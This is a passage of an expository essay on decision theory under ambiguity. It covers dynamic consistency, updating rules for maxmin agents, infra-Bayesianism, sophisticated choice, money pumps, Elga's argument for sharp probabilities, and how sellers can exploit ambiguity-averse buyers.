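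Other rules for choice under ambiguity face similar restrictions. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give a condition similar to rectangularity for agents who assign probabilities to their priors. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study people who choose how much to consume over time and calculate a plan's value today from its possible values tomorrow. On the standard assumption that better outcomes never make a plan worse, they must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means that adding the same utility to every outcome doesn't change their attitude to ambiguity. The maxmin rule has this property, but the smooth rule with a square root does not.

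### Letting the plan shape the update

In *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep both of Ellsberg's preferences and give up consequentialism. Their agent conditions only some of her priors, and which ones depends on her plan and on the other options she had.

Suppose the agent in the urn example starts by considering every possible mix of black and yellow balls. After the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, red is at least as likely as black if the urn holds no more than 30 black balls.

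- If yellow paid nothing, she planned to bet on red. She keeps the mixes with 0 to 30 black balls, so red has at least a 1/2 chance and black could have none.
- If yellow paid $100, she planned to bet on black. She keeps the mixes with 30 to 60 black balls, so black has at least a 1/2 chance and red could have as little as 1/3.

She therefore carries out both plans. In general, she compares her plan with every available alternative that would have paid the same on yellow. She finds the priors under which the plan is still at least as good as all of these alternatives, and takes the plan's lowest value after the news under any of them. She then keeps every prior under which the plan's value after the news is at least that high. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this works for any maxmin agent and any event that has positive probability under all her priors. The method also keeps as many priors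 as dynamic consistency allows. If her set is rectangular for the news, she drops none, and the method is the same as full Bayesian updating.

The mixes she can keep depend on the menu of options she faces. If she can bet only on red or black, she can keep just the mix with 30 black balls in both cases, because it makes red and black equally likely and leaves her willing to follow either plan. Now suppose she also has a third option, which gives her a utility of 0.6 if the ball isn't yellow and pays the same as the other bets if it is. Her plans do not change, but to carry out the plan to bet on red, she must now think that red has at least a 0.6 chance, so she can keep only mixes with up to 20 black balls. To carry out the plan to bet on black, she can keep only mixes with 45 or more, so no mix works for both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this dependence on the menu is unavoidable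 for agents who follow the maxmin rule both before and after the news.

The updated set is better taken as a description of how she will choose than of what she believes about the urn. As beliefs, these updates would be strange, because "not yellow" is evidence for more black balls, yet when yellow paid nothing she discards the mixes that made this news most likely. Hanany and Klibanoff suggest that, psychologically, such updating can be seen as rationalising an earlier choice.

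It does remove her reason to avoid information. When yellow pays $100, she now bets on black whether or not she waits for the news, so waiting does her no harm. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extended the approach to other kinds of ambiguity-averse agents and to regret-based rules.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar idea, called resolute choice, in 1990. A resolute agent decides on the best plan at the start and later acts on it because she decided on it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. But McClennen also held that an agent who strictly preferred her plan at the start should not be indifferent about carrying it out later. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no maxmin updating rule can guarantee this, so their agent is always willing to follow her plan but may be just as willing to do something else.

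Epstein and Schneider object to letting closed branches count, and illustrate the problem with a saver who has the same wealth, information and future prices in two situations. The only relevant difference is what prices would have been if last year had turned out differently. In one version of Hansen and Sargent's robust control approach, her updated priors depend on her whole original plan, so she may spend different amounts in the two situations. Her behaviour is harder to defend than that of the agent at the urn, who can at least say that she chose black as part of a bet with known odds.

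### Carrying the lost payoff along

Infra-Bayesianism achieves a similar result by changing the beliefs themselves. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced it in 2020 in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. Its basic object is a pair (m, b). Here m is a measure over states whose total need not be 1, and b is a constant that is never negative. The pair gives an act f the value

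Σ m(s)u(f(s)) + b,

where the sum is over the states s. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs that meets some technical conditions, and it values an act at the lowest figure that any pair in the set gives. An ordinary set of priors is the special case in which every measure sums to 1 and every constant is 0.

When the agent learns that E has happened, she deletes the part of each measure that lies outside E. But she adds to the constant what her plan g would have earned there:

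new b = old b + Σ m(s)u(g(s)), summed over the states outside E.

She then rescales all the values in the same way, so that a utility of 0 throughout E is worth 0 and a utility of 1 throughout E is worth 1. Rescaling does not affect how she ranks her options.

In the urn, a prior that gives black a probability of β gives yellow a probability of 2/3 − β. After "not yellow", the measure from that prior has 1/3 on red and β on black. The constant is 0 if yellow paid nothing, and 2/3 − β if yellow paid $100.

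| Payment on yellow | Bet on red | Lowest value | Bet on black | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | β | 0 |
| $100 | 1/3 + (2/3 − β) | 1/3 | β + (2/3 − β) | 2/3 |

The lowest values match those of Ellsberg's four bets before the draw, so she carries out both plans. This is true of every plan, because the updated value of an act f, before rescaling, is the original value of "f on E, g elsewhere". Hanany and Klibanoff report that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler used the same ranking in 1992 for agents with other kinds of preferences.

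Unlike Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, this update depends only on what she would have received on yellow, not on which other options were on the menu. Their result about menus doesn't apply because after the news she is no longer an ordinary maxmin agent. Each measure now has its own constant, which works rather like the penalty on a prior in the variational rule. But the objection about closed branches still applies in full, since the constant records winnings she can no longer receive.

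Kosoy and Appel wanted a theory of learning for agents that cannot describe their whole environment. A hypothesis in this theory can leave most things unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a class of hypotheses that each recommend one action in each situation. Such a hypothesis guarantees that the reward for this action, plus a score for the situation it leads to, will be at least a certain amount on average, but it predicts nothing about any other action.

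The regret in such a bound is the gap between what the agent earns and what she could have guaranteed if she had known from the start which hypothesis was true. A useful bound shows that the average gap shrinks as she gains experience. The bound applies only if one of her hypotheses is true, but a hypothesis that predicts little is more likely to be true than a complete description of the environment.

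The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. Suppose an agent bets repeatedly on draws from the urn, and her only hypothesis is that it has between 20 and 40 black balls. The best she can guarantee is the 1/3 chance on red. If she always bets on red, she has no regret by this standard, even if the urn has 40 black balls and betting on black would win 4/9 of the time. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares these agents with standard learning methods on worst-case performance, which is what they are designed for. Doing well by that measure doesn't show that they would earn more on average.

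### Choosing only plans she will follow

An agent can also keep her preferences and her way of updating, but foresee that she will change her mind. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. A sophisticated agent, in his sense, works out what she will do later and chooses the best plan she will actually follow.

Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, applies this to the three-colour urn by adding a safe option. Before the draw, the agent can take $50 if the ball isn't yellow, or wait and bet on red or black for $100 after hearing "not yellow". If the ball is yellow, she gets the same fixed payment in every case. With every mix in her set, and utility proportional to money, the plans have these values at the start:

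| Plan | Yellow pays $0 | Yellow pays $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Wait, then bet on black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Take the safe option | 1/6 | 1/2 |

She uses full Bayesian updating, so she knows that she will bet on red after hearing "not yellow". If yellow pays nothing, she also prefers that plan in advance, so she waits. If yellow pays $100, her favourite plan is to wait and then bet on black, but she knows she won't follow it. Waiting is then worth only 1/3, so she takes the safe option. She would pay up to $16.67 for a way to commit herself to betting on black, since this would raise the value of her best plan from 1/2 to 2/3.

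Economists often describe such a person as several selves playing a game against each other. Siniscalchi thinks this is a poor account of what one individual does, and shows how to define sophistication through her choices between whole decision trees. When yellow pays $100, she is indifferent between a tree that lets her choose red or black later and one that lets her bet only on red, but she prefers a tree that lets her bet only on black. An observer who sees these choices at the start can infer that she expects to bet on red if she has the chance, and that she would rather not have that chance.

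This repair lets her keep both of Ellsberg's preferences when she can commit, and she never acts on a false prediction about herself. But she may end up with a plan she considers worse than another that was open to her.

### When to stop testing

In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) show how foreseen changes of mind affect someone deciding when to stop gathering information. In one example, the head of a biotech company is testing a drug. A breakthrough will eventually prove that the drug works if it does, but will never come if it doesn't. Testing costs money, and at any time she can stop and either launch the drug or abandon it.

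Suppose the right decision has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0, each year of testing reduces utility by 0.1, and a working drug produces a breakthrough at an average rate of one a year. Each year without a breakthrough divides the odds that the drug works by about 2.7. A Bayesian who starts at 50 per cent gives up after about 2.2 years without a breakthrough, when her probability has fallen to 10 per cent, because the chance of a breakthrough then no longer justifies the utility lost by waiting.

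Now suppose that a maxmin agent starts with every probability from 50 to 80 per cent. At first, her worst case is 50 per cent, because she is mainly afraid of paying for tests on a useless drug, so she makes the same plan as the Bayesian. After 2.2 years without a breakthrough, her probabilities run from 10 to 31 per cent, and she is more afraid of abandoning a drug that works. Her lowest expected utility is 0.69 if she gives up and 0.80 if she continues until her highest probability has also fallen to 10 per cent, so she goes on testing for another 1.4 years.

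A sophisticated agent foresees the delay, but in this example she can't do better by stopping earlier. From her point of view at the start, the delay lowers the project's value from 0.79 to 0.76. She would pay about four months' testing costs to bind herself to the original date.

When the range of probabilities is wider, the later delay can do her so much harm that she does better to stop before it begins. Auster and colleagues show that she may then stop at random, at a rate chosen to protect her against both kinds of mistake. She usually does this around the time her worst case would switch, and typically well before a Bayesian would find it reasonable to stop. She might look stubborn to an outsider on one occasion and hasty on another. If the ambiguity is large enough, her testing time can even increase with the true probability that the drug is useless.

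An agent with a rectangular set of priors would do none of this. In the usual models of this kind, the same initial prior remains the worst throughout, and she stops testing when her probability reaches one of two fixed limits, as a Bayesian would. Her plans are steadier, but someone who saw only her testing decisions could mistake her for a Bayesian with that prior.

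## Can such agents be exploited?

An agent who changes her mind after hearing some news may trade one way before it and back again afterwards, paying each time. Critics say that people with Ellsberg's preferences can be exploited in this way, but they use the word for quite different harms. An agent suffers a sure loss if her trades leave her with less in every state than if she had made none, and somebody else then has her money. She may also lose nothing but get a dominated outcome, meaning that another plan open to her would have paid more in every state. Or she may pass up a sure gain, such as a free $5, and finish where she started, without anyone having taken anything from her.

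### Bets taken all at once

A maxmin agent won't accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose in every state, even though she has no single probability. Suppose that her utility is proportional to money and that she accepts a bet X only if L(X), its lowest expected value over her set of priors, is at least zero. Take any bets X₁, …, Xₙ that she accepts, and any prior P in the set. Then

E_P[X₁ + … + Xₙ] = E_P[X₁] + … + E_P[Xₙ] ≥ L(X₁) + … + L(Xₙ) ≥ 0.

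A package that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value under P, so these bets cannot form a Dutch book. Because the inequality holds for every P in the set, worst-case values are superadditive, meaning that a package is worth at least the sum of its parts. In the 90-ball urn, for example, $90 tickets on black and on yellow are each worth nothing to her if she considers every possible mix of the two colors, but together they are worth $60.

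She is also safe if she judges each new bet together with what she already owns. No trade she accepts then reduces the lowest expected value of her whole position, so no series of trades can leave her worse off in every state. For example, once John has paid $40 for the ticket that covers his $100 of medical bills, he won't sell it back for less than $53.

Peter Walley's condition for avoiding sure loss applies to anyone who names the highest price at which she would buy each of several bets. It requires that no combination of purchases at those prices, in any amounts, lose money in every state. If John offered $60 for a ticket on heart disease and $60 for a ticket on staying healthy, he would lose $20 for certain. His actual prices, $25 and $47, are safe. Prices meet the condition exactly when at least one probability measure gives every bet an expected value no lower than its price. Avoiding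 a Dutch book therefore requires at least one probability measure that supports your prices, but doesn't require you to settle on only one.

De Finetti reached the stronger conclusion by making the agent name one price at which she would either buy or sell. If she cannot refuse a bet, having a range of probabilities can lead to a sure loss. Suppose she knows nothing about the mix of red, black and yellow balls in another urn, and must either buy or sell a $100 ticket on each colour at $49. Her worst-case expected loss on the red ticket is $49 if she buys and $51 if she sells, so she buys. If she treats the other colours the same way, she pays $147 for three tickets and collects $100 whichever colour is drawn. To avoid a sure loss in every such case, an agent who takes the bets one at a time must use prices that fit a single probability measure.

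This argument is sound for an agent who must take one side of each bet and considers each bet separately. But if she follows the maxmin rule and knows about all three choices in advance, she will sell all three tickets. This earns her $47 whichever ball comes out, so she doesn't need an exact probability for red to make that choice.

### Two swaps around a piece of news

News removes the protection that the proof gives her, because she judges her later trades by different priors. Suppose a winning bet on the 90-ball urn pays $90, and the agent holds a bet on "red or yellow". She considers every mix, conditions every prior on what she learns, and naively expects to keep to her plans. A trader then does the following:

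1. He offers to swap her bet for one on "black or yellow" for $1. Her own bet is worth $30 to her and the new one $60, so she pays.
2. Someone draws a ball and tells her whether it is yellow.
3. If it isn't, the trader offers to swap her bet back for another $1. Her bet now wins only on black and is worth nothing in the worst case, while the old one wins on red and is worth $30. She pays again.

| Ball drawn | If she makes no trades | If she trades | Loss |
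|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $90 | $88 | $2 |
| Black | $0 | −$2 | $2 |
| Yellow | $90 | $89 | $1 |

This is a money pump. The trader can charge her much more, almost $30 for each swap, without knowing anything about the urn.

Changing how she updates only changes the direction of the trades. With maximum likelihood updating, she would keep "black or yellow" after hearing "not yellow". But if she starts with a bet on black alone, she will pay $1 to swap it for a bet on red, then another $1 to swap back after hearing "not yellow".

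Every remedy for inconsistent plans stops the money pump. The table gives the worst-case value of her position at the start when she is offered the trades above.

| Remedy | What she does | Value to her | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Refuses the first swap, because she knows she would swap back | $30 | She misses a position worth $59 |
| Commitment | Swaps once and binds herself not to swap back | $59, less the price of binding herself | Up to $29 |
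| Keeping to her plan | Swaps once and later refuses to swap back | $59 | A prize she can no longer win affects her choice |
| Rectangular priors | Refuses the first swap, because she now prefers "red or yellow" | $30 | She loses one of Ellsberg's preferences |

Foresight is the easiest remedy to defend, since it requires only that she predict her own choices correctly. But it protects her only against offers she expects. If she thinks the first swap is final and the trader returns after the news, she will pay him again. A Bayesian who conditions on the news doesn't need foresight. Every trade she accepts has a non-negative expected value under the same prior, so her trades can't add up to a sure loss.

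The money pump therefore shows that an ambiguity-averse agent can be exploited if she is naive, but not that she can't be rational. Even with foresight, she ends up with "red or yellow" when she would rather have committed herself to "black or yellow". But this outcome isn't dominated, because "red or yellow" pays more if the ball is red.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tried to show that a set of priors causes trouble even when the agent learns nothing between her choices. He concluded that perfect rationality requires exact probabilities, although two rational people with the same evidence might have different ones. Let H be a proposition such as "it will rain tomorrow". Someone offers the agent bet A and, right after she answers, bet B.

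| Choice | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A alone | −$10 | $15 |
| Bet B alone | $15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

She knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and doesn't change her opinion of H between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one of the bets. She doesn't have to accept both, since someone almost certain of H does better with bet B alone. But refusing both leaves her with nothing when she could have had $5 for certain.

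An agent who gives H an exact probability p always satisfies this premise. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, so she accepts it if p is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, so she accepts it if p is above 0.4. Since every probability is below 0.6 or above 0.4, she accepts at least one of the bets.

Now suppose that she takes every probability from 0.1 to 0.8 seriously. The expected value of bet A then runs from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B from −$7.50 to $10. If she judges each bet alone, maximality and E-admissibility let her accept or refuse either one, so she may refuse both. If her default is not to bet, inertia requires her to refuse both. Isaac Levi knew that his rule could have this result and accepted it, because he saw no obligation to use the same probability in two different decisions. Elga finds refusing both bets absurd, but admits that he has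 no argument beyond asking readers to picture someone who does so.

### The rules that Elga rejects

Some rules for agents with a range of probabilities do require the agent to accept at least one of the bets. Under the midpoint rule, the agent bets as if her probability were the midpoint of her range, here 0.45. She would pay at most $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga objects that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should not support an exact price either.

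Elga originally claimed that an agent who follows the midpoint rule bets just as if she had exact probabilities. He withdrew this claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) and credited the philosopher Sarah Moss with a counterexample. The urn of unknown colours is another. Each colour could have any probability from 0 to 1, so the agent values a $100 ticket on each at $50. No single probability measure gives all three colours a probability of one half, and she would again lose $47 for certain if she bought the three tickets at $49 each.

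Another proposal is that acting narrows the agent's range of probabilities. If she refuses bet A, she drops every probability below 0.6 and therefore accepts bet B. But this makes her change her beliefs without any evidence. Someone unsure about rain could rationally put on either a poncho or a suede jacket, but under this proposal, choosing the poncho would make her confident of rain.

She could instead keep the same beliefs but plan to accept bet B when she refuses bet A. Or one could call the two refusals irrational together, even though each is permissible by itself. Elga answers both suggestions with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused bet A and now considers bet B, and in another she has been offered only bet B. Her beliefs and the results of accepting or refusing are the same in both situations, so Elga concludes that rationality can't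 require her to accept bet B in only one of them. He also thinks rationality doesn't require her to keep a plan if breaking it doesn't bother her.

This is the objection to closed branches again. A defender of resolute choice will deny that Sally's earlier refusal is irrelevant. She will also find Elga's comparison with mirrors too hasty, because sticking to a plan, unlike keeping a mirror, often leaves people richer.

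### Looking ahead

The maxmin rule doesn't permit an agent who looks ahead to refuse both bets, though Elga listed it among the rules that do. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the lowest expected values the agent will face when she considers bet B, taking into account whether she accepted bet A.

| Earlier choice | Accept bet B | Refuse bet B |
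|---|---|---|
| Accepted bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refused bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will accept bet B to protect herself if she accepts bet A, and will refuse it if she refuses bet A. Her choice about bet A is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, so she accepts both bets. She also refuses bet B in both of Sally's situations, whether she has refused bet A or was never offered it.

In the errata, Elga concedes that his argument fails against the maxmin rule. He thanks Teddy Seidenfeld, who had pressed related points in a long correspondence, and cites Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, who found the mistake independently. He then objects instead that the rule can make an agent pay to avoid relevant information, which is a real drawback but unrelated to the two bets.

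Chandler proved in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the result doesn't depend on the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Let *a* be the agent's lowest probability for H.

- If a is above 0.4, bet B alone has a lowest expected value of 25a − 10 dollars, which is positive. If she refuses bet A, she will therefore accept bet B.
- If a is 0.4 or less, refusing bet A is worth at most $0 to her in the worst case. Accepting it is worth at least $5, because she can then accept bet B as well. She therefore accepts bet A.

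The proof assumes that the agent knows her own beliefs, expects to remember her choice, and is certain that she will follow the rule and not change her mind about H. These are mild assumptions about a perfectly rational agent. Chandler points out that Elga gives no reason to condemn an agent who refuses both bets when these assumptions fail. The ban on dominated options doesn't rule out refusing both either, because the agent never chooses directly between "both bets" and "neither".

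The same reasoning applies to any series of choices if the agent learns nothing between them. If she has a complete and transitive ranking of final positions and works backwards from the last choice, she will reach the position she ranks highest among those available. A maxmin agent does this, and the position she reaches can't pay less in every state than another she could have reached. Any argument that she can be exploited therefore has to assume that she learns something between choices, as in the two-swap example, or that she doesn't foresee her own choices.

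### When she may do either

Under the permissive rules, an agent who looks ahead can still refuse both bets. Chandler imagines an agent whose priors include one that makes H certain and one that makes it impossible. She thinks she has a 50% chance of accepting bet B, whatever she does about bet A. Under the prior that makes H certain, refusing bet A has an expected value of $7.50 and accepting it −$2.50, so E-admissibility allows her to refuse. When she is then offered bet B, E-admissibility allows her to refuse that too, because refusing is better under the prior that makes H impossible. Maximality is more lenient than E-admissibility, so it also permits both refusals.

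Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, repaired the permissive rules by making the agent guard against her own later choices. Under his rule, an act must belong to a sequence of present and future choices that is best under at least one prior. The agent must also avoid an act that might lead to a bad sequence if another act would guarantee a good one. If she accepts bet A, she ends up with either bet A alone or both bets, and each outcome is best under some prior. If she refuses bet A, she might also refuse bet B, and refusing both is not best under any prior. So she must accept bet A, and may then accept or refuse bet B.

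The rule meets Elga's demands because it doesn't give the agent exact betting prices, forbids her from refusing both bets, and never makes her consider what she has already turned down. Oddly, the order of the offers matters, since she has to accept whichever bet comes first. It is also odd that the rule applies only to her own future choices, so she may refuse bet A if her twin will decide about bet B, even though she herself will receive the winnings. Sud replies that the two cases feel different to most people, since nobody would call either twin irrational for the joint result.

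A commenter in *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum debate about Elga's paper, gave much the same answer as Sud. Accepting bet A removes any chance of ending up with neither bet, so it is sometimes better than refusing and otherwise can't be compared with it. An opponent objected that vague probabilities were supposed to make bet A optional. The commenter replied that it is optional when offered alone, but not when bet B will follow. This seems right, since knowing about a second offer can change anyone's reasons for accepting the first. The commenter also asked whether having inexact probabilities is any worse than using an exact number merely because it occurred to you. Elga's argument doesn't settle this, since he never says which number to use.

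Sud found a game that his approach can't handle. A contestant, Michael, knows nothing about whether a proposition q is true. He first picks one of doors 1 to 3, then one of doors 4 to 6, and receives the total of the two prizes. For each pair of doors, the table gives the total if q is true, then the total if q is false.

| | Then door 4 ($4, −$4) | Then door 5 (−$4, $4) | Then door 6 ($2, $2) |
|---|---|---|---|
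| Door 1 ($9, $5) | $13, $1 | $5, $9 | $11, $7 |
| Door 2 ($5, $10) | $9, $6 | $1, $14 | $7, $12 |
| Door 3 ($8, $7) | $12, $3 | $4, $11 | $10, $9 |

If Michael ignores his first choice when he makes his second, any of doors 4 to 6 could be best, depending on the probability of q. But whether or not q is true, doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 1 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6. So whichever door he opens first, he may end up with a dominated pair. Sud concludes that this game repairs Elga's argument against permissive rules. A maxmin agent with foresight avoids this problem by opening doors 3 and 6, which guarantee her at least $9.

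### Can she predict herself?

Mahtani objects that people with vague beliefs can't predict their own bets. Suppose someone briefly shows you a large jar of sweets and asks whether it holds at least 150. You will answer if there is a prize, but you could easily have given the opposite answer. She thinks people bet in the same way on whether it will rain in London at midday on a distant date. They reliably accept very good odds and refuse very bad ones, but in between they choose on a whim and may choose differently five minutes later. Such an agent can't predict what she will do about bet B, so she can't take that into account when deciding about bet A.

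Mahtani therefore sets a harder test. A satisfactory rule should allow for unstable choices when beliefs are vague, and still explain why it would be stupid to refuse both of Elga's bets. The maxmin rule fails because it leaves almost no room for choices to vary on a whim. Elga's own view has a similar problem, because if anyone with unstable choices is irrational, then nearly everyone is, and not just by the standards of an ideal agent. Mahtani thinks the rules about plans and sequences could pass the test, but their defenders still have to answer Elga's objection about Sally.

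Mahtani's test is fair for a theory of ordinary people with vague opinions. It doesn't show that someone who really follows the maxmin rule will go wrong, since such a person can predict her own choices. Sud's rule does better on this test than the rules Mahtani considers. It allows the agent to choose on a whim when she faces a single bet, and it requires her to accept bet A because she can't predict what she will do next. The rule fails only in more complicated cases, such as the game with the doors.

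Other replies reject Elga's premise. Moss compares an agent with vague beliefs to someone in a moral dilemma, who may act on one view and later genuinely change her mind. If much time has passed and she has struggled with the question, refusing both bets may not seem irrational. Mahtani accepts this, but notes that Elga's bets come in quick succession and concern something hardly worth agonising over. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that Elga's requirements are too strong, and that an agent can make a reasonable series of decisions without meeting all of them. Their reply is the better one for someone who favours a permissive rule. An agent who refuses both bets forgoes $5, but she doesn't let anyone take money from her.

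### Pumping an agent with gaps in her ranking

An agent whose ranking has gaps can end up with a dominated outcome through simple choices. If she thinks the 90-ball urn contains 20 to 40 black balls, and a winning bet pays $90, she can't rank a bet on red against a bet on black, even when one of them carries a bonus of up to $10. In a type of case that Sud credits to Bradley, the agent first decides which of the two bets to improve by $1, then chooses between the improved bet and the other one. If she improves red and then takes black, she misses the extra dollar she could have had by improving black instead. Sud's rule can't prevent this, since the agent may make the same mistake whichever bet she improves.

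This becomes a money pump when trades replace the improvements. The agent starts with a bet on red plus $1. Someone offers to swap it for a bet on black, and she may accept because the two are unranked. He then offers to swap the bet on black for a bet on red without the $1, and she may accept that too. She has lost $1 in every state, without learning anything or misunderstanding the offers.

Johan Gustafsson uses a pump of this kind in his 2022 book on money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The pump is weaker than the two-swap example in that the agent may make the trades but doesn't have to. Under Bewley's inertia assumption, she keeps her original bet. Gustafsson must therefore also assume that a rational agent's preferences shouldn't even permit a sure loss.

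Another philosopher, Elliott Thornley, replied that she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. She may swap red plus $1 for black, but she will then refuse plain red. Sami Petersen worked out a more formal version for longer decision trees, in which her choices must together fit a plan that no other plan beat at the start. This version also covers Bradley's case, because improving red and then taking black is worse than another available plan.

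The policy stops the money pump, but it makes her current choice depend on her earlier ones. She refuses plain red because of an offer that is no longer open, so anyone who accepts Elga's argument about Sally will reject the policy.

A different objection is that the policy gradually makes the agent act as if her preferences were complete. Once she has turned down red plus $1 in favor of black, she will also refuse plain red and red plus 50 cents, as would someone who thinks black is worth at least $1 more than red. If she later turns down red plus $9, she will act as though the difference were at least $9. After enough refusals, an observer might take her for a Bayesian who assigns black a high probability. Petersen calls this effect "trammelling" and argues that it is limited.

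This objection doesn't revive the money pump, because an agent who behaves like a Bayesian is safe from it. It matters to those who want her to keep treating the options as unranked. They can reply that the direction of the effect depends on what she happened to choose first. If she had chosen red over black plus $9, she would now act as if red were the better bet, and in an unrelated problem she could still go either way. No complete ranking describes everything she was willing to do at the start. But if all her decisions belong to one long sequence, she may lose this freedom early, and she will then have made the kind of more or less arbitrary choice she gave up exact probabilities to avoid.

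### Selling under secret rules

An organisation could profit from ambiguity aversion without any such sequence of trades. Economists have studied this in mechanism design, the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people to reveal what they know. Subir Bose and Ludovic Renou showed in 2014 that a designer can create ambiguity by sending people messages with unknown odds before they report their information. The designer can then achieve some outcomes that would otherwise give people a reason to lie. Alfredo Di Tillio, Nenad Kos and Matthias Messner showed in 2017 that a seller can sometimes earn more from an ambiguity-averse buyer by committing to a selling procedure and hiding part of it.

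For example, a seller has an object that is worthless to him. He knows that the buyer values it at $10 with probability 1/2, and at $20 or $30 with probability 1/4 each. If he names a price, he can earn at most $10 on average, by asking for either $10 or $20. Instead, he seals one of two rules in an envelope, asks the buyer what the object is worth to her, and then applies the rule.

| Value the buyer states | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
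|---|---|---|
| $10 | No sale | Sale at $10 |
| $20 | Sale at $20 | No sale |
| $30 | Sale at $30 | Sale at $30 |

A buyer who values the object at $30 gains nothing if she tells the truth. If she says $10, she gains $20 under rule 2 but nothing under rule 1. If she says $20, she gains $10 under rule 1 but nothing under rule 2. A maxmin buyer who has no idea which rule is in the envelope values all three answers at zero, so she has no reason to lie. The same holds for buyers with lower values, and the seller can break the ties with a small payment for honest answers. Before these payments, he earns $12.50 on average under either rule, so the buyer can't tell which one he chose by comparing their profits. A Bayesian who gave the rules equal chances would say $10 and expect to gain $10.

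The maxmin buyer has not suffered a sure loss, since she pays no more than the object is worth to her. But she passed up a lie that could not have hurt her and might have gained her $20, which left the seller better off.

She could protect herself by randomizing, as with Raiffa's coin. If she uses a random device to say $20 with probability 2/3 and $10 with probability 1/3, her expected gain is about $6.67 under either rule. But she gets this benefit only if she follows the result. Once the answer is drawn, her worst case is again zero, so even a small payment for honesty would tempt her to tell the truth instead.
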